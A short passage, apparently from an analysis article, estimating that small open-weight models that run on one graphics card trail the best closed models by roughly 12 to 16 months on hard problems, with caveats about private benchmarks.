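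The lag in months on hard problems is more of a guess. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five to nine months behind closed models, and adding the seven months between large and small open models puts the small ones 12 to 16 months behind. The seven months come from a broad index made up mostly of public tests, and small models seem to do worse on hard private ones, so the lag could be longer. On this estimate, a model that runs on one graphics card in December 2026 is roughly as capable as the best closed models from the second half of 2025, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but has poorer recall of facts. Qwen4-35B-A3B may shorten the lag, but it had no score on Epoch's index the day after its release.
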